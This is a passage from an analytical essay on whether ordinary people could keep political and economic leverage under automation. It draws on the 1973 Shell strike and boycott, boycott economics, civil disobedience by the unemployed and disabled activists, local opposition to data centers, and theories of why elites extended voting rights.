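In late January more than 4,000 workers walked out of five refineries and three chemical plants, and the union asked the public to stop buying Shell products. The union spent nearly half a million dollars on the campaign, which used billboards, radio spots and millions of leaflets with the slogan "Shell? No!" Its best argument was that a company that didn't care about polluting its workers' bodies wouldn't care about polluting anything else. Eleven environmental groups backed the strike within about a week. The Sierra Club didn't join until March, and many of its members wrote to object that a refinery's working conditions were not an environmental issue, according to *This Day in Labor History*, a post on the history and politics blog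 Lawyers, Guns & Money. By April the union was also asking people to boycott Gulf Oil, which supplied most of Shell's crude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Union Calls Shell Boycott*.

The strike itself seems to have had little effect on output. Weisberg and Erlandson wrote that Shell's daily production continued as normal, so strikers could claim unemployment benefits, which the law allowed when a strike hadn't shut the plant. In Texas Monthly's *Labor Pains*, a pipe fitter at Shell's Deer Park complex near Houston remembered strikebreakers going through the gates "like nothing is going on." But a report reprinted in The Militant, a socialist newspaper, said the walkout had closed all of Shell's plants in the Southwest. Any closures must have been brief, because Shell's refineries processed a record amount of oil that spring.

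The evidence on sales is harder to reconcile. Shell's US sales had fallen by 20–25% by April, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money, whose account of the strike draws on an article by the historian Robert Gordon. But Shell's own figures, in *Shell's Net Earnings Up 32 Percent for Second Quarter* (1973) from the company newsletter Shellegroph, show that gasoline sales from April to June were 14% higher than a year earlier, even though the strike and boycott lasted for about two of those three months. If April's sales had been 20% below the previous year's, sales in May and June would have had to be about 31% above it, which seems very unlikely for a company already operating at or near capacity. The reported fall may have been brief, or may have covered only Shell's own filling stations or certain regions, so it is poor evidence that the boycott reduced Shell's gasoline sales by a fifth.

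The timing was also bad for a boycott because gasoline was scarce. Stocks east of the Rockies in late February were 17 million barrels lower than a year before, according to *Big league photography* (1973), an issue of Shell Review, the newsletter at Shell's refinery in Wood River, Illinois. In a shortage, other buyers will usually take what boycotters leave. Weisberg and Erlandson reported that other oil companies helped Shell by buying its gasoline. Drivers who avoided Shell stations had no way to know whose fuel they were buying elsewhere.

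The union ran short of money before Shell did. It was paying large sums in strike benefits, though each picket got only $25 a week, and many members wanted to go back to work. In May the workers at Deer Park, Shell's largest refinery, settled. The blog post says the local defied its national leaders, while Priest writes that the leaders agreed to the deal because they feared the local might leave the union. The other locals soon signed similar contracts, and the strike ended in early June.

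The contract created safety committees where workers could give their views, but managers kept the final say. Shell also agreed to let the union review its pension fund and challenge decisions about it, and provided some of the health statistics the union had requested. Pay was hardly in dispute, since the union had already accepted the industry's offer of an immediate 6% raise and another 27 cents an hour in January 1974.

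Writers disagree about who won. A university archive's note on *Liberation News/Noticias de Liberación* lists the settlement among the labor victories of 1973, while Priest calls the committees a "greatly watered down version" of what the union wanted. Lawyers, Guns & Money says the strike was "not exactly won", but that nearly all of the union's later contracts had much stronger safety clauses. In These Times quoted the biographer of the union's chief strategist, Tony Mazzocchi, as saying the strike had helped build a stronger movement because members learned that they couldn't win such fights alone.

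Shell won on the main demand, power over safety decisions. The boycott also can't have produced the better terms at the companies that had agreed to joint committees before it began. But it may have helped push Shell to compromise, and Shell later admitted that the union's traveling speakers had been very effective. That would fit King's finding that publicity matters more than lost sales.

### Who pays the buyers

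The strikers had only $25 a week and so little spending to withhold, so the boycott depended on people whose income Shell didn't control. Most households get their money from some mix of wages, capital and government payments, and each source makes them depend on someone different.

People who live on wages depend on an employer who needs their work. They are usually well placed to boycott because the company they boycott is not their employer. A nurse can refuse to buy Shell gasoline without risking her pay. Because there are millions of employers, no single one can stop the wages of many boycotters. The weakness, which Kulveit and colleagues identified, is that people can no longer spend these wages if their work disappears.

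People who live on capital depend on profits, rents and interest, and on the laws that protect their property. They don't need anyone to hire them, so automation could leave them with more to spend. But they are a small group. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of all household-owned stock. Someone with shares in hundreds of companies would lose almost nothing by boycotting one of them, but would lose money if a campaign hurt business profits in general. If income moved from wages to capital, the people best able to boycott automated firms would often be profiting from them.

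Pensions, benefits and other government payments already make up nearly a fifth of Americans' personal income. People who live on them depend on the government, which can attach conditions to the money. In 2017 the city of Dickinson, Texas, required residents who applied for grants to repair hurricane damage to promise not to boycott Israel. The city had applied a state law on government contractors to households, and it soon dropped the condition for individuals. A fixed payment that the law guarantees to everyone would be harder to use this way than a grant that officials approve case by case.

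### What the firm sells, and to whom

A boycott by households also needs a firm that sells to households. The simplest version of the arithmetic is:

share of revenue lost = share of household spending withdrawn × households' share of revenue

Suppose 10% of a firm's household buyers leave, and they spend as much as the ones who stay. A firm that gets 70% of its revenue from households loses 7% of its total revenue. A firm that gets 15% from them loses 1.5%, which it might not be able to distinguish from an ordinary bad month.

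Some buyers spend much more than others. Moody's Analytics, an economic research company, estimated in 2025 that the top 10% of American earners accounted for about half of consumer spending, up from about 36% three decades earlier. Spending was much less concentrated in the government's household survey, where the top *fifth* accounted for a little under 40% in 2023, though such surveys tend to miss some of what rich people buy.

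If the higher estimate is right, a boycott by a few of the richest households could hurt a firm more than one by a much larger number of other households. Suppose that a firm's customers spend in the same pattern and that one in ten households outside the richest tenth stops buying. The firm with 70% of its revenue from households would lose only 3.5% of its revenue, even though 9% of all households had joined. If one in five of the richest tenth stopped buying instead, it would lose 7%, although they make up only 2% of households.

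Many of the firms that matter most to automation sell little to households. In its 2025 fiscal year, the chipmaker Nvidia earned about $115 billion of its $130 billion in revenue from products for data centers and about $11 billion from gaming, its main consumer business. If a tenth of its gaming customers had left, Nvidia would have lost less than 1% of its revenue. Households pay for some of those data centers indirectly, through subscriptions and purchases from advertisers, but a buyer would have to work out which products depended on which chips, the same difficulty that the Shell strikers' call to boycott Gulf faced.

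Bad publicity can still hurt firms that sell to governments. *Blacklisted Businesses*, a study in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, found that after activists called boycotts against companies, those companies won fewer government contracts, Congress invited them to testify less often, and politicians returned a larger share of their campaign donations. These losses came from officials who did not want to be associated with the companies. A boycott can therefore hurt a firm this way even if nobody stops shopping there, but only if officials care what the public thinks.

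### Boycotts of 2025 and 2026

Recent boycotts have drawn a lot of attention, but good sales figures are available for only a few. A 2026 campaign urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over the politics and military work of its maker, OpenAI. Organizers counted pledges and market researchers counted deleted apps, but neither number shows how many paying customers left. Target faced a boycott in 2025 after it ended some of its diversity programs. Its comparable sales from February to April were 3.8% lower than a year earlier, and its chief executive listed the reaction, tariffs and weak consumer confidence among the causes. That isn't enough to tell how much of the fall the boycott caused.

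Tesla offers better evidence. In early 2025, protesters outside its showrooms urged people to sell their Teslas and their shares because its chief executive, Elon Musk, was helping President Trump cut federal agencies. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly vehicle registrations in more Democratic and more Republican counties. It estimated that without the reaction to Musk's politics, Tesla would have sold 67–83% more vehicles in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025, or at least a million more. It also estimated that the reaction raised other companies' sales of electric and hybrid vehicles by 17–22%.

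That effect is far larger than King's view of the typical boycott would suggest. Buying a car is a rare and visible choice, which makes it easier to change than a weekly habit, and other companies also sold electric cars. Many of Tesla's customers were fairly well-off Democrats, so Musk had angered people whose business he needed. But most of the period came before the showroom protests, so the estimate mainly captures people who decided on their own not to buy a Tesla, which organizers of a boycott can't count on.

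The effect of the lost sales is less clear. Musk told investors in April 2025 that he would spend less time on government work, and he left at the end of May, but his appointment limited him to 130 days a year anyway. Tesla's worldwide deliveries fell by about 9% in 2025, partly because of Chinese competition, a changeover in its best-selling model and the end of an American tax credit. Its revenue from cars fell by 10%, but its total revenue fell by only 3%, partly because its energy business, which sells large batteries to power companies, grew by more than a quarter. Tesla's share price rose by about 11% over the year, as investors bet on self-driving taxis and robots.

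## Civil disobedience by people whose work is not needed

People with no job to walk out of and little money to withhold can still sit down in a road or refuse to leave an office. Civil disobedience should therefore survive automation better than strikes or boycotts. Whether it does depends partly on how it is supposed to work, which philosophers and organizers have understood differently.

### Persuading and obstructing

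The American political philosopher John Rawls gave the most widely accepted definition of civil disobedience. In a passage from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), reprinted as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, he described it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. It appeals to the majority's sense of justice. Participants act openly and accept the legal penalty, partly to prove they are sincere. Rawls thought civil disobedience could warn the majority but was "not itself a threat".

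He was writing only about nearly just democracies, and he set three conditions for breaking the law in one. The injustice should be serious and clear, such as denying a minority the vote. The protesters should already have tried the normal legal appeals in good faith and failed. If many groups have equally good reasons to disobey, they should coordinate so that they don't destroy respect for the law.

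The first condition is a problem for people who have lost their work to machines. Rawls thought that citizens whose basic liberties are secure should not normally break the law over economic policies such as taxes, because reasonable people disagree about whether those policies are unjust. Someone who loses their job to automation and wants an income has roughly this kind of complaint. Rawls accepted that more forceful resistance is sometimes justified, but he called it militant action and distinguished it from civil disobedience.

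The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* similarly distinguishes persuasion, which tries to change opponents' minds, from coercion, which imposes burdens on them. Activists who occupy land in the path of an oil pipeline use coercion, because they want to delay construction whether or not the company agrees with them. Some philosophers hold that civil disobedience must use only persuasion. Martin Luther King Jr. came to think that appeals to conscience also needed "some form of constructive coercive power".

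Persuasion works only if a majority cares and can make the government act, while obstruction works only if the target can't easily do without whatever the protesters are blocking. Neither requires a job, since, as Piven pointed out, other people rely even on those without work to follow the rules. Instead of withholding work, they can break those rules by blocking a road or an office, which disrupts order and cuts off access.

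### The American unemployed in the 1930s

By March 1933 at least 12 million Americans were out of work. In *The unemployed workers’ movement*, a chapter of their book *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Piven and the sociologist Richard Cloward describe how some of them fought back, often under Communist leaders. When marshals came to evict a family, crowds blocked the stairs or carried the furniture back in afterwards. According to one history, crowds returned 77,000 families to their homes in New York City, though that number is hard to check.

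Crowds also filled relief offices, where officials decided who got food and rent money, and refused to leave until they received aid. In one 30-day period, observers at five New York offices recorded 196 demands from unemployed groups, and officials granted 107. Larger protests won larger concessions. Chicago's mayor suspended evictions in August 1931 after a riot at an eviction left three people dead. When the city halved relief the next year, 25,000 people marched through the city center, and officials quickly borrowed federal money to reverse the cut. Not all of this was civil disobedience, since some crowds fought the police or looted food.

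Hardly anyone needed the labor of the unemployed, but officials needed quiet streets, functioning relief offices and votes. In some big industrial cities, the unemployed were a majority of voters. Cities soon ran out of money, so their mayors began lobbying Washington on behalf of the poor. In *The Unemployed Fight Back* (Kagan 2020), Piven says that local officials wrote to congressional committees with the message "Send money now or troops later."

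Federal relief grants began in May 1933. Total spending on relief rose from $794 million that year to more than $1.8 billion in 1935, and at one point 20 million people were receiving it. But in October 1934 President Roosevelt said that direct federal relief should end. A public jobs program replaced it, but even at its peak the program employed only about one in four of the unemployed. Everyone else had to return to state and local agencies, some of which stopped giving relief altogether. New Jersey issued licenses to beg. Unemployment insurance, which Congress created in 1935, has lasted, but it pays people for a limited time after they lose a job and does not cover those who have never been hired.

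Officials found ways to end the obstruction without making many arrests. New York limited delegations to between three and five people and barred staff from giving out relief while a delegation was in the building. Chicago sent the groups' complaints to an office far from the relief stations, and the groups lost members once they could no longer win anything on the spot. Employers do much the same when they redesign a plant so that fewer people are able to shut it down.

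### Whether the poor should organize

Piven and Cloward concluded that poor people win concessions by disrupting institutions, and that organizers usually waste the opportunity by trying to build permanent organizations. Their main example from the 1930s was the Workers' Alliance of America, a national federation of unemployed groups that claimed 600,000 members in 1936. Its leaders wrote to the president, drafted bills and campaigned for friendly candidates. Congress voted down its relief bill and later cut the jobs program, and the Alliance dissolved in 1941. Piven and Cloward argued that a government has to deal with unrest but can ignore an organization that no longer causes any.

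They thought disruption wins most when an economic crisis has made voters unpredictable and politicians nervous, though even then the government decides what to concede. They also did not expect the gains to last. In an earlier book they had argued that American welfare grows when mass unemployment causes disorder and shrinks again afterwards, as Phenomenal World (2020) summarizes it.

In the 1980 critique *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, Massad doubted that protest had caused the increase in relief at all. A study of 120 urban areas found that relief spending had been rising since December 1929, with a peak each winter, even though most of the protests after March 1930 took place in New York, Chicago and Detroit. In the Indiana city that sociologists called "Middletown", relief costs rose by 600% between 1929 and 1933 without any protest. After the largest demonstrations of the period,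 on March 6, 1930, spending fell over the next four months, as it did every spring. Massad thought the obvious need for relief explained most of the increase.

This evidence seriously weakens the claim that crowds forced cities to spend more in the first years of the Depression. It does less damage to the claim about federal relief, because politicians in Washington could react to riots in Chicago without waiting for one in Indiana. In a later interview with Kagan, Piven said the government would have done something anyway, but not on the same scale. That claim is more plausible but much harder to test.

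The British historian Eric Hobsbawm made a different objection in The New York Review of Books in 1978. He agreed that organizations are often useless at starting revolts and sometimes get in the way, but argued that they become indispensable "from the second day on". Without an organization, protesters have nobody to work out what they want, so the government designs concessions to suit itself. They also have nobody to defend what they win. His example was a 1948 revolt by laborers in the Peruvian highlands, which forced the great estates to sign collective contracts but left almost no trace. American workers kept more of what they won in the 1930s because they ended the decade with unions.

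Piven and Cloward's careers suggest that they didn't entirely disagree. In their book they recognized that unions help protect earlier gains, according to Democracy Uprising's *Can Frances Fox Piven's Theory of Disruptive Power Create the Next Occupy?*, and in the 1980s they founded an organization that helped win a federal law on voter registration. But the Workers' Alliance shows that an organization can fail to protect anything if it can't threaten trouble.

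### Argentina's road-blockers

Argentina's unemployed had more leverage than a crowd in a relief office because they could block things that other people needed. Their movement began around Cutral-Có and Plaza Huincul, two oil towns in Patagonia. When the government privatized the national oil company, YPF, its employment in the area fell from about 4,200 to 600, while the wells kept producing. In June 1996 residents blocked the highways there for nearly a week. A judge arrived with border police to clear them, found about 20,000 people in the road, said the case was outside her jurisdiction and left. The provincial governor then came to negotiate and promised to provide food and jobs and to restore gas and electricity.

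Roadblocks spread, and the people who set them up became known as *piqueteros*, or picketers. By one count, there were 140 roadblocks in 1997, 514 in 2000 and 2,336 in 2002, by which time more than a fifth of the workforce was unemployed. According to the encyclopedia entry *Piqueteros*, the protesters blocked strategic roads and bridges to get into relief programs that were supposed to be open to anyone who qualified. The government needed the roads for trade and needed to avoid deaths. In June 2002 police killed two young protesters near a bridge into Buenos Aires, and within a week the interim president had moved up the next election.

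The piqueteros mostly wanted *planes*, small monthly payments that often came with a few hours of community work. The government paid about 140,000 of these in an average month of 1997 and more than 200,000 that October, when the country held congressional elections. A much larger program in 2002 paid about 2 million people 150 pesos a month, then worth roughly $45. Brazil had introduced unemployment insurance in 1986, so Piven went too far in her American Sociological Review address when she credited the roadblocks with forcing the first unemployment subsidies in Latin America's history. Argentina's economy had also collapsed by 2002, and a government facing looting and mass poverty might have expanded payments without the roadblocks. The smaller concessions of the late 1990s are better evidence that roadblocks worked, because officials often made them to reopen a particular road.

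The piquetero movement faded as the economy recovered. The government gave some of its leaders official posts, while more radical groups stayed outside. América Latina Genera (2014), a Spanish-language case study, describes the piqueteros as no longer an important force but notes that teachers, oil workers and students had adopted their methods. The 2002 program closed to new applicants, but payments continued in another form. In 2009 Argentina began paying a monthly allowance for the children of unemployed and informal workers, and it still does. So gains from disruption can last, although many people outside the movement also had reasons to support payments for children.

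### Twenty-five days in San Francisco

In 1973 Congress banned discrimination against disabled people in any program that received federal money. The ban, known as Section 504, had little effect until the Department of Health, Education and Welfare issued detailed rules, which the department still hadn't done four years later. The new secretary, Joseph Califano, wanted to review the draft, and disabled activists feared that he would weaken it. On April 5, 1977, they occupied or demonstrated at the department's offices in about ten cities.

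Many of the protesters had been shut out of regular jobs, and the office could have run without the work of those who had them. In San Francisco, up to 150 of them stayed on one floor for 25 days, some without their usual medical equipment or attendants. They inconvenienced the staff but caused much less disruption than a blocked highway would have. The Carter administration needed to avoid the sight of police dragging people out of wheelchairs, particularly after Carter had promised in his campaign to issue the rules. Califano signed them on April 28, largely in the form the activists wanted.

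The occupation in Washington, D.C., lasted only about 28 hours. Califano's department refused to let food in, and the protesters gave up. In San Francisco the mayor sent mattresses and the Black Panther Party brought hot meals every day. The two groups had the same demand and similar public sympathy, so the difference was mostly that the San Francisco protesters had food.

The case is close to Rawls's idea of civil disobedience, since the protesters openly appealed to a principle of equality that Congress had already accepted. It also fits poorly with Piven and Cloward's contrast between disruption and organization, because a national coalition of disability groups had set the deadline and planned the protests, and committees inside the San Francisco building handled tasks from medical care to press relations. When the Reagan administration tried to loosen the rules in the early 1980s, many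 of the same groups organized against the effort, and the administration backed down in 1983. The rules later became a model for the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990.

The activists' demand also gave them an advantage over the unemployed of the 1930s. Once Califano signed the rules, disabled people could enforce them in court, whereas a relief payment depends on the government funding it every year.

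### What is left to block

An automated economy would still need land, electricity, water and roads, but some parts of it would be hard to obstruct. If software decided on benefits and sent the money electronically, the poor would have no relief office to crowd into. A finished data center may need only about a hundred staff, and its output leaves through cables. A crowd at the gate could delay repairs, but the owner could often move much of the computing to another site.

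Companies are easier to obstruct before they build, when they need permission. American opponents of data centers have made good use of this. They complain mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and lost farmland, and less about automation. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between late March and June 2025, though about three-quarters of that was only delayed. The news organization Heatmap counted at least 25 projects that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024.

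Opponents got most of these results lawfully. They packed hearings, persuaded councils to refuse permits and sued over faulty procedures. In September 2025 Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis minutes before a council vote that it seemed likely to lose. Arrests have been rare, though police arrested three people at a council meeting in Port Washington, Wisconsin, in December 2025. The disturbance did not stop the project.

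Companies sometimes build a canceled project somewhere else, and the tallies of cancellations don't record how often. These four cases had quite different results.

| Place | What opponents achieved | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Caledonia, Wisconsin | Microsoft dropped its site in October 2025 | The neighboring village of Mount Pleasant, where Microsoft was already building, approved 15 more data centers in January 2026 |
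| Tucson, Arizona | The city council unanimously refused to annex the site in August 2025 | The developer went ahead under county rules, with a design that used less water |
| Saline Township, Michigan | The township board refused to rezone farmland in September 2025 | The developer sued, the township settled, and the project went ahead on the same land |
| Prince William County, Virginia | A judge voided the rezoning for a huge complex in August 2025 because the county had not given proper notice | The developers appealed |

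One project in effect moved next door, two continued on their original sites, and one went to a higher court. Even a successful campaign may therefore only delay a large company. If a company plans 20 equal data centers and opponents force two of them to move, making each six months late, the company loses 5% of its planned computing in the year when all 20 should have been running. To do serious damage, opponents would have to win in many places at once or persuade a state to stop all data center construction.

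Residents have still won some concessions. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to keep its data centers from raising other customers' bills, and said it would not ask for local property tax breaks. Residents could in principle demand more, such as a share of the profits. But their leverage comes from local governments' power over land, which a state or national government can take away. Like construction workers, they also have the most leverage while companies are racing to build, and much less once the buildings are up.

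### When the authorities clear the road

Lawful obstruction can last as long as a court case, but an illegal blockade lasts only until the authorities are willing and able to clear it. The more damage it does, the more reason they have to clear it. In February 2022, Canadian protesters against COVID-19 vaccine rules used trucks and cars to block the Ambassador Bridge, which carries about a quarter of the trade in goods between Canada and the United States. Car factories on both sides of the border cut production within days. The blockade gave a small group of people a great deal of leverage, but police removed them in less than a week.

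Remote sites can take longer to clear. Thousands of people joined the camps near the Standing Rock reservation in North Dakota in 2016 to stop the Dakota Access oil pipeline. They helped delay it for months. But the authorities cleared the last main camp in February 2017, after a new president ordered officials to speed up approval, and oil was flowing by June. The pipeline company then sued the environmental group Greenpeace over its part in the protests. A jury awarded the company more than $660 million in 2025, which the judge later cut by about half. Damages that large could deter organizations from taking part in protests even where the police do nothing.

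Protesters can also block a road for years and still lose. From 2006 to 2010, residents of Gualeguaychú in Argentina blocked a bridge to Uruguay to protest a pulp mill on the Uruguayan side of the river. Argentina's government largely left them alone. The blockade kept out tourists and trucks, but the mill didn't depend on the bridge and opened in 2007.

A government needs willing police to clear a road by force, at least until machines can do it, but if it pays people's income, it can also threaten to stop the payments. In December 2023 Argentina's new president, Javier Milei, announced that people who blocked roads would lose their welfare payments. The piqueteros of the 1990s had very little income that the government could take away. Later protesters had more to lose because they received welfare payments that the earlier roadblocks had helped to win.

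## Whether votes need economic power behind them

People who lose their welfare payments for blocking a road can still vote against the president who stopped the payments. But Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to decide less once governments no longer need most people's work and taxes.

Whether they are right depends on why elites gave more people the right to vote, what people win by voting, and what stops a government from taking the vote away or ignoring it. Ordinary people may have needed economic power to win the vote without needing it to keep the vote.

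### Why elites gave other people the vote

In the early nineteenth century, small groups of wealthy men ran most European states. Over the next hundred years they gave the vote to millions of poorer people who were likely to tax them. The best-known explanation is that the rich feared revolution. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) turns this idea into a mathematical model that also explains why the rich didn't just hand out money instead.

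In the model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. The poor usually can't organize a revolt, but a crisis such as a slump or a lost war occasionally makes one possible. A revolt would destroy part of the country's wealth and take the rest from the rich, so the rich will pay a good deal to prevent it. They could tax themselves and share out the money, but the poor know that nothing will force the rich to keep paying once the crisis is over. Extending the franchise makes future payments believable because the poor majority then sets the tax rate, even in quiet years.

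Suppose the rich can transfer at most T a year to each poor person, and a revolt is possible in any given year with probability q. People value a payment next year at a fraction β of the same payment now. During a crisis, the two offers are worth:

promised transfers = T × (1 + βq / (1 − β))

the vote = T / (1 − β)

If T is $1,000 and β is 0.95, the vote is worth $20,000 to each poor person. If a revolt is possible in one year out of ten, the promise is worth only $2,900. Poor people who expected to gain $10,000 each from a revolt would turn down the promise but accept the vote.

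A stronger opposition can therefore end up without the vote. If a revolt were possible in more than about 47% of years, the promise would be worth over $10,000, and the rich could stay in power by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state decades before it became a real democracy.

The same arithmetic applies to people who are about to permanently lose the power to revolt. For them q is zero in every later year, so a promise is worth only this year's $1,000, and they have every reason to insist on something permanent. The model shows how a threat of revolt can win the vote, but not whether the vote would last once the threat is gone, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can withdraw it. They acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes harder once those people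 have formed parties.

British history fits the first part fairly well. In 1831 the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he was proposing reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots broke out in Hyde Park in 1866, and a second reform the next year raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, although the First World War explains some of that increase.

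Aidt and Jensen (2014) also found statistical support in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, a study of European countries from 1820 to 1938. They reasoned that a revolution in one country would frighten elites in the others, regardless of conditions in their own countries. One more revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a two-percentage-point rise in the share of men who could vote and 75% higher odds of a major reform. Some hidden cause might explain both, but they calculated that it would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as everything they controlled for, including income, war and education.

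In *Democracy by mistake*, the political scientist Daniel Treisman (2020) reviewed all the democratizations he could identify between 1800 and 2015, using eight definitions of the term. Mass unrest preceded at least three-quarters of them. But Acemoglu and Robinson's full theory, in which rulers share power to make a promise of redistribution believable, fit only about 5%, and five theories of deliberate choice together fit only 29%. In 74% of cases, rulers' mistakes helped bring about democracy. Some rulers called votes they wrongly expected to win, and others shot protesters, which brought out larger crowds.

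Identifying a mistake takes some hindsight, and a blunder only topples a ruler if somebody can exploit it. Treisman's results therefore count more against the idea of a bargain than against the idea that democracy needed pressure from below. They also suggest another way automation could matter, since a ruler who didn't depend on human police or workers could probably survive more mistakes.

Przeworski (2009) found in *Conquered or Granted?* that elites extended the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats, but to women apparently because of electoral calculations. In the largest group of countries, where women gained the vote some time after men, politicians supported reform if they faced real competition and thought women would favor their party, according to *Women & the Vote*. People who pose no threat of revolution can therefore still gain the vote, provided that parties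 already compete for office.

### Soldiers and educated workers

Another explanation is that a government needing millions of conscripts may have to offer them something in return, and the vote costs less than good wages. Italy extended the vote to most men in 1912, while conscripts were fighting in Libya. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting teenagers to fight in Vietnam.

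In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested whether conscription promoted democracy in countries around the world since the Napoleonic Wars. Conscription made countries more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime. They found no link between conscription and other aspects of democratization, and no sign that conscript armies protected democracies from coups. Treisman found that the need to motivate soldiers fit only about 5% of democratizations. He thought defeat in war mattered more often, because it discredited rulers or let the winners impose new institutions.

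A third explanation is that employers came to need educated workers, so the rich gained something from paying for public schools and had less to fear from voters who wanted them. Von Knebel (2026) reviews this theory in *Tearing at the Seams?* and notes a weakness in it, which is that a factory owner paid for schools immediately, while the benefits took decades to arrive and went mostly to other employers.

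Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, gave a broader version of this argument. Nineteenth-century factories mostly used unskilled workers, whose wages stayed low, and the rich feared how they would vote. Twentieth-century factories needed workers who could read instructions and repair machines. Their wages rose, incomes became more equal, and the rich had less to lose from majority rule. From 1900 to 2017, democracy was more common in richer and more equal countries, even after Boix allowed for lasting differences between countries.

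The history of schooling fits poorly with the education theory, however. In a 2021 study of 109 countries over 200 years, the political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that state-run primary schools appeared almost a century before democracy on average. In three-quarters of the countries that democratized, most children had access to primary school before the transition. Rulers who wanted educated workers could evidently get them without introducing democracy.

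### The case that automation would undo democracy

In 2021 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, used Acemoglu and Robinson's work to argue that democracy may not last. He first pointed out that nearly all states were dictatorships for most of the 5,000 years since states first appeared, and that democracy has been common for only about two centuries. Other trends have lasted that long and then reversed, including the rise of democracy in ancient Greece.

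Garfinkel then argued that industrialization made elites more willing to accept democracy in two ways. It gave them less to lose, because voters can't divide up a car factory as easily as a landed estate, and because employers benefit from public schools. It also made refusing democracy more dangerous, because workers gathered in cities, armies needed conscripts, and unrest could damage long supply chains.

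Full automation would reverse both. Machines could break up protests, and neither strikes nor draft resistance would put any pressure on elites. Most people might live on welfare payments while a few lived on investments. Voters would have more reason to demand a large share of the wealth, and taking it would disrupt production less. Owners would no longer gain from paying for other people's schooling or health. Garfinkel thought nobody could be confident about this, but he would bet against democracy.

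The long history is the weaker part of Garfinkel's case. For nearly all of those 5,000 years, people lived in poor farming societies, so we can learn little from them about a very rich society full of machines. Garfinkel himself also pointed out that some trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have continued for well over a thousand years. His argument about incentives is stronger because it explains what would change and why elites would care.

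Von Knebel reached a similar conclusion but added reasons why democracies have lasted. They have tended to grow faster, win more of their wars and use information better than dictatorships. Automation could erode each advantage. Machines might do research equally well under a dictator, and AI could help a central government process the kind of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. Von Knebel thought democracy was most likely to fail in one of two ways. Inequality could give the rich more and more to lose from elections, leading them to block redistribution and make inequality worse, or automated armies could let rulers stop relying on citizens.

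Von Knebel acknowledged that some of the supporting evidence is mixed. One study of 132 countries found that dictatorships innovate less, but others found no such link. He also doubted that fear of revolt had been the main force behind democracy, which removes a large part of Garfinkel's argument. His main evidence was that countries with more privately owned guns are no more democratic, but this is a poor test because most uprisings depend more on crowds, strikes and mutinies than on guns kept at home.

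Boix was less pessimistic, at least about rich countries. He agreed that AI could make owners less willing to fund schools and welfare, and could give them enough money to block reforms. But he expected elected governments to try to keep their voters by responding before things got that bad, with retraining, new payments or limits on the technology. He also thought greater wealth makes losing an election easier to bear, since an extra dollar matters less to rich people.

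For a tax that takes a fixed percentage of income, the last point works only if the value of an extra dollar falls faster than income rises. A 2008 estimate that Boix cites, based on happiness surveys, suggests that it falls slightly faster, by about 1.26% for each 1% rise in income. On that estimate, the same tax rate would hurt someone ten times richer about 55% as much. That would help, but owners may also resent losing control of their companies, and getting richer wouldn't necessarily make them mind that less.

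### Votes that outlasted the reason for them

If Garfinkel is right, people should have trouble keeping the vote after elites stop needing them. Some past events partly test this. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, two years after it lowered the voting age to 18, and 18-year-olds can still vote. Other democracies, including Britain and France, also ended conscription without taking the vote from anyone. American factory employment fell from nearly 19.5 million in 1979 to about 12 million in 2014, and unions lost most of their private-sector members, but factory workers kept the vote.

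Elites have also taken the vote from people whose work they needed. Around 1900, southern American states used literacy tests, poll taxes and other rules to stop Black men from voting, even though the region's cotton farms relied heavily on Black labor. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. Planters wanted cheap, obedient workers, which gave them a reason to keep those workers from voting. Democracy also collapsed in many countries in Europe and elsewhere between the world wars, when economies still depended on human labor and armies on conscripts. Boix counts 28 countries with competitive elections and votes for all men after the First World War, but only 13 in 1940.

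Being needed has therefore not been enough to protect the vote, and people have kept the vote after becoming less needed in one way. But none of these cases goes as far as full automation. Young Americans who no longer had to fight still worked and paid taxes, and most people who lost factory jobs found others.

Researchers also disagree about how secure democracy is now. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023. Treisman, in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, accepts that democracy is eroding in some places but calls fear of a global slide into autocracy "premature". Boix likewise finds little evidence of reversals in developed countries, although trust in politicians has fallen a long way. The share of Americans who thought politicians cared about their opinions fell from almost 80% in the late 1950s to about 20% by the early 2020s.

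### What votes win for people with little else

American pensioners show what people can win with votes after they stop working. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell used decades of surveys to trace how Social Security, the public pension, turned older people into the country's most politically active age group. It gave them income, free time and a benefit to defend. Poorer people usually take less part in politics, but poorer pensioners were especially active on the issue of Social Security because they depended on it most.

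Politicians paid attention to older voters. When the Reagan administration proposed sharp cuts to Social Security's early-retirement benefits in May 1981, the Senate passed a resolution against them 96–0. Two years later, with the program running out of money, Congress raised the retirement age, but only for people then aged 45 or younger. The poverty rate among older Americans fell from 35% in 1959 to about 10% in the mid-1990s.

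Campbell's evidence can't show exactly how much of this came from voting, because generous pensions made older people more politically active and their activity then protected the pensions. Pensioners also had many allies, since most Americans hoped to retire one day. Welfare recipients, whom Campbell compared with the pensioners, took even less part in politics than their incomes and education would predict. She put this down to the demeaning process of proving that they qualified. People who lived on government payments might therefore be more politically active if they received a universal income than if officials approved payments case by case.

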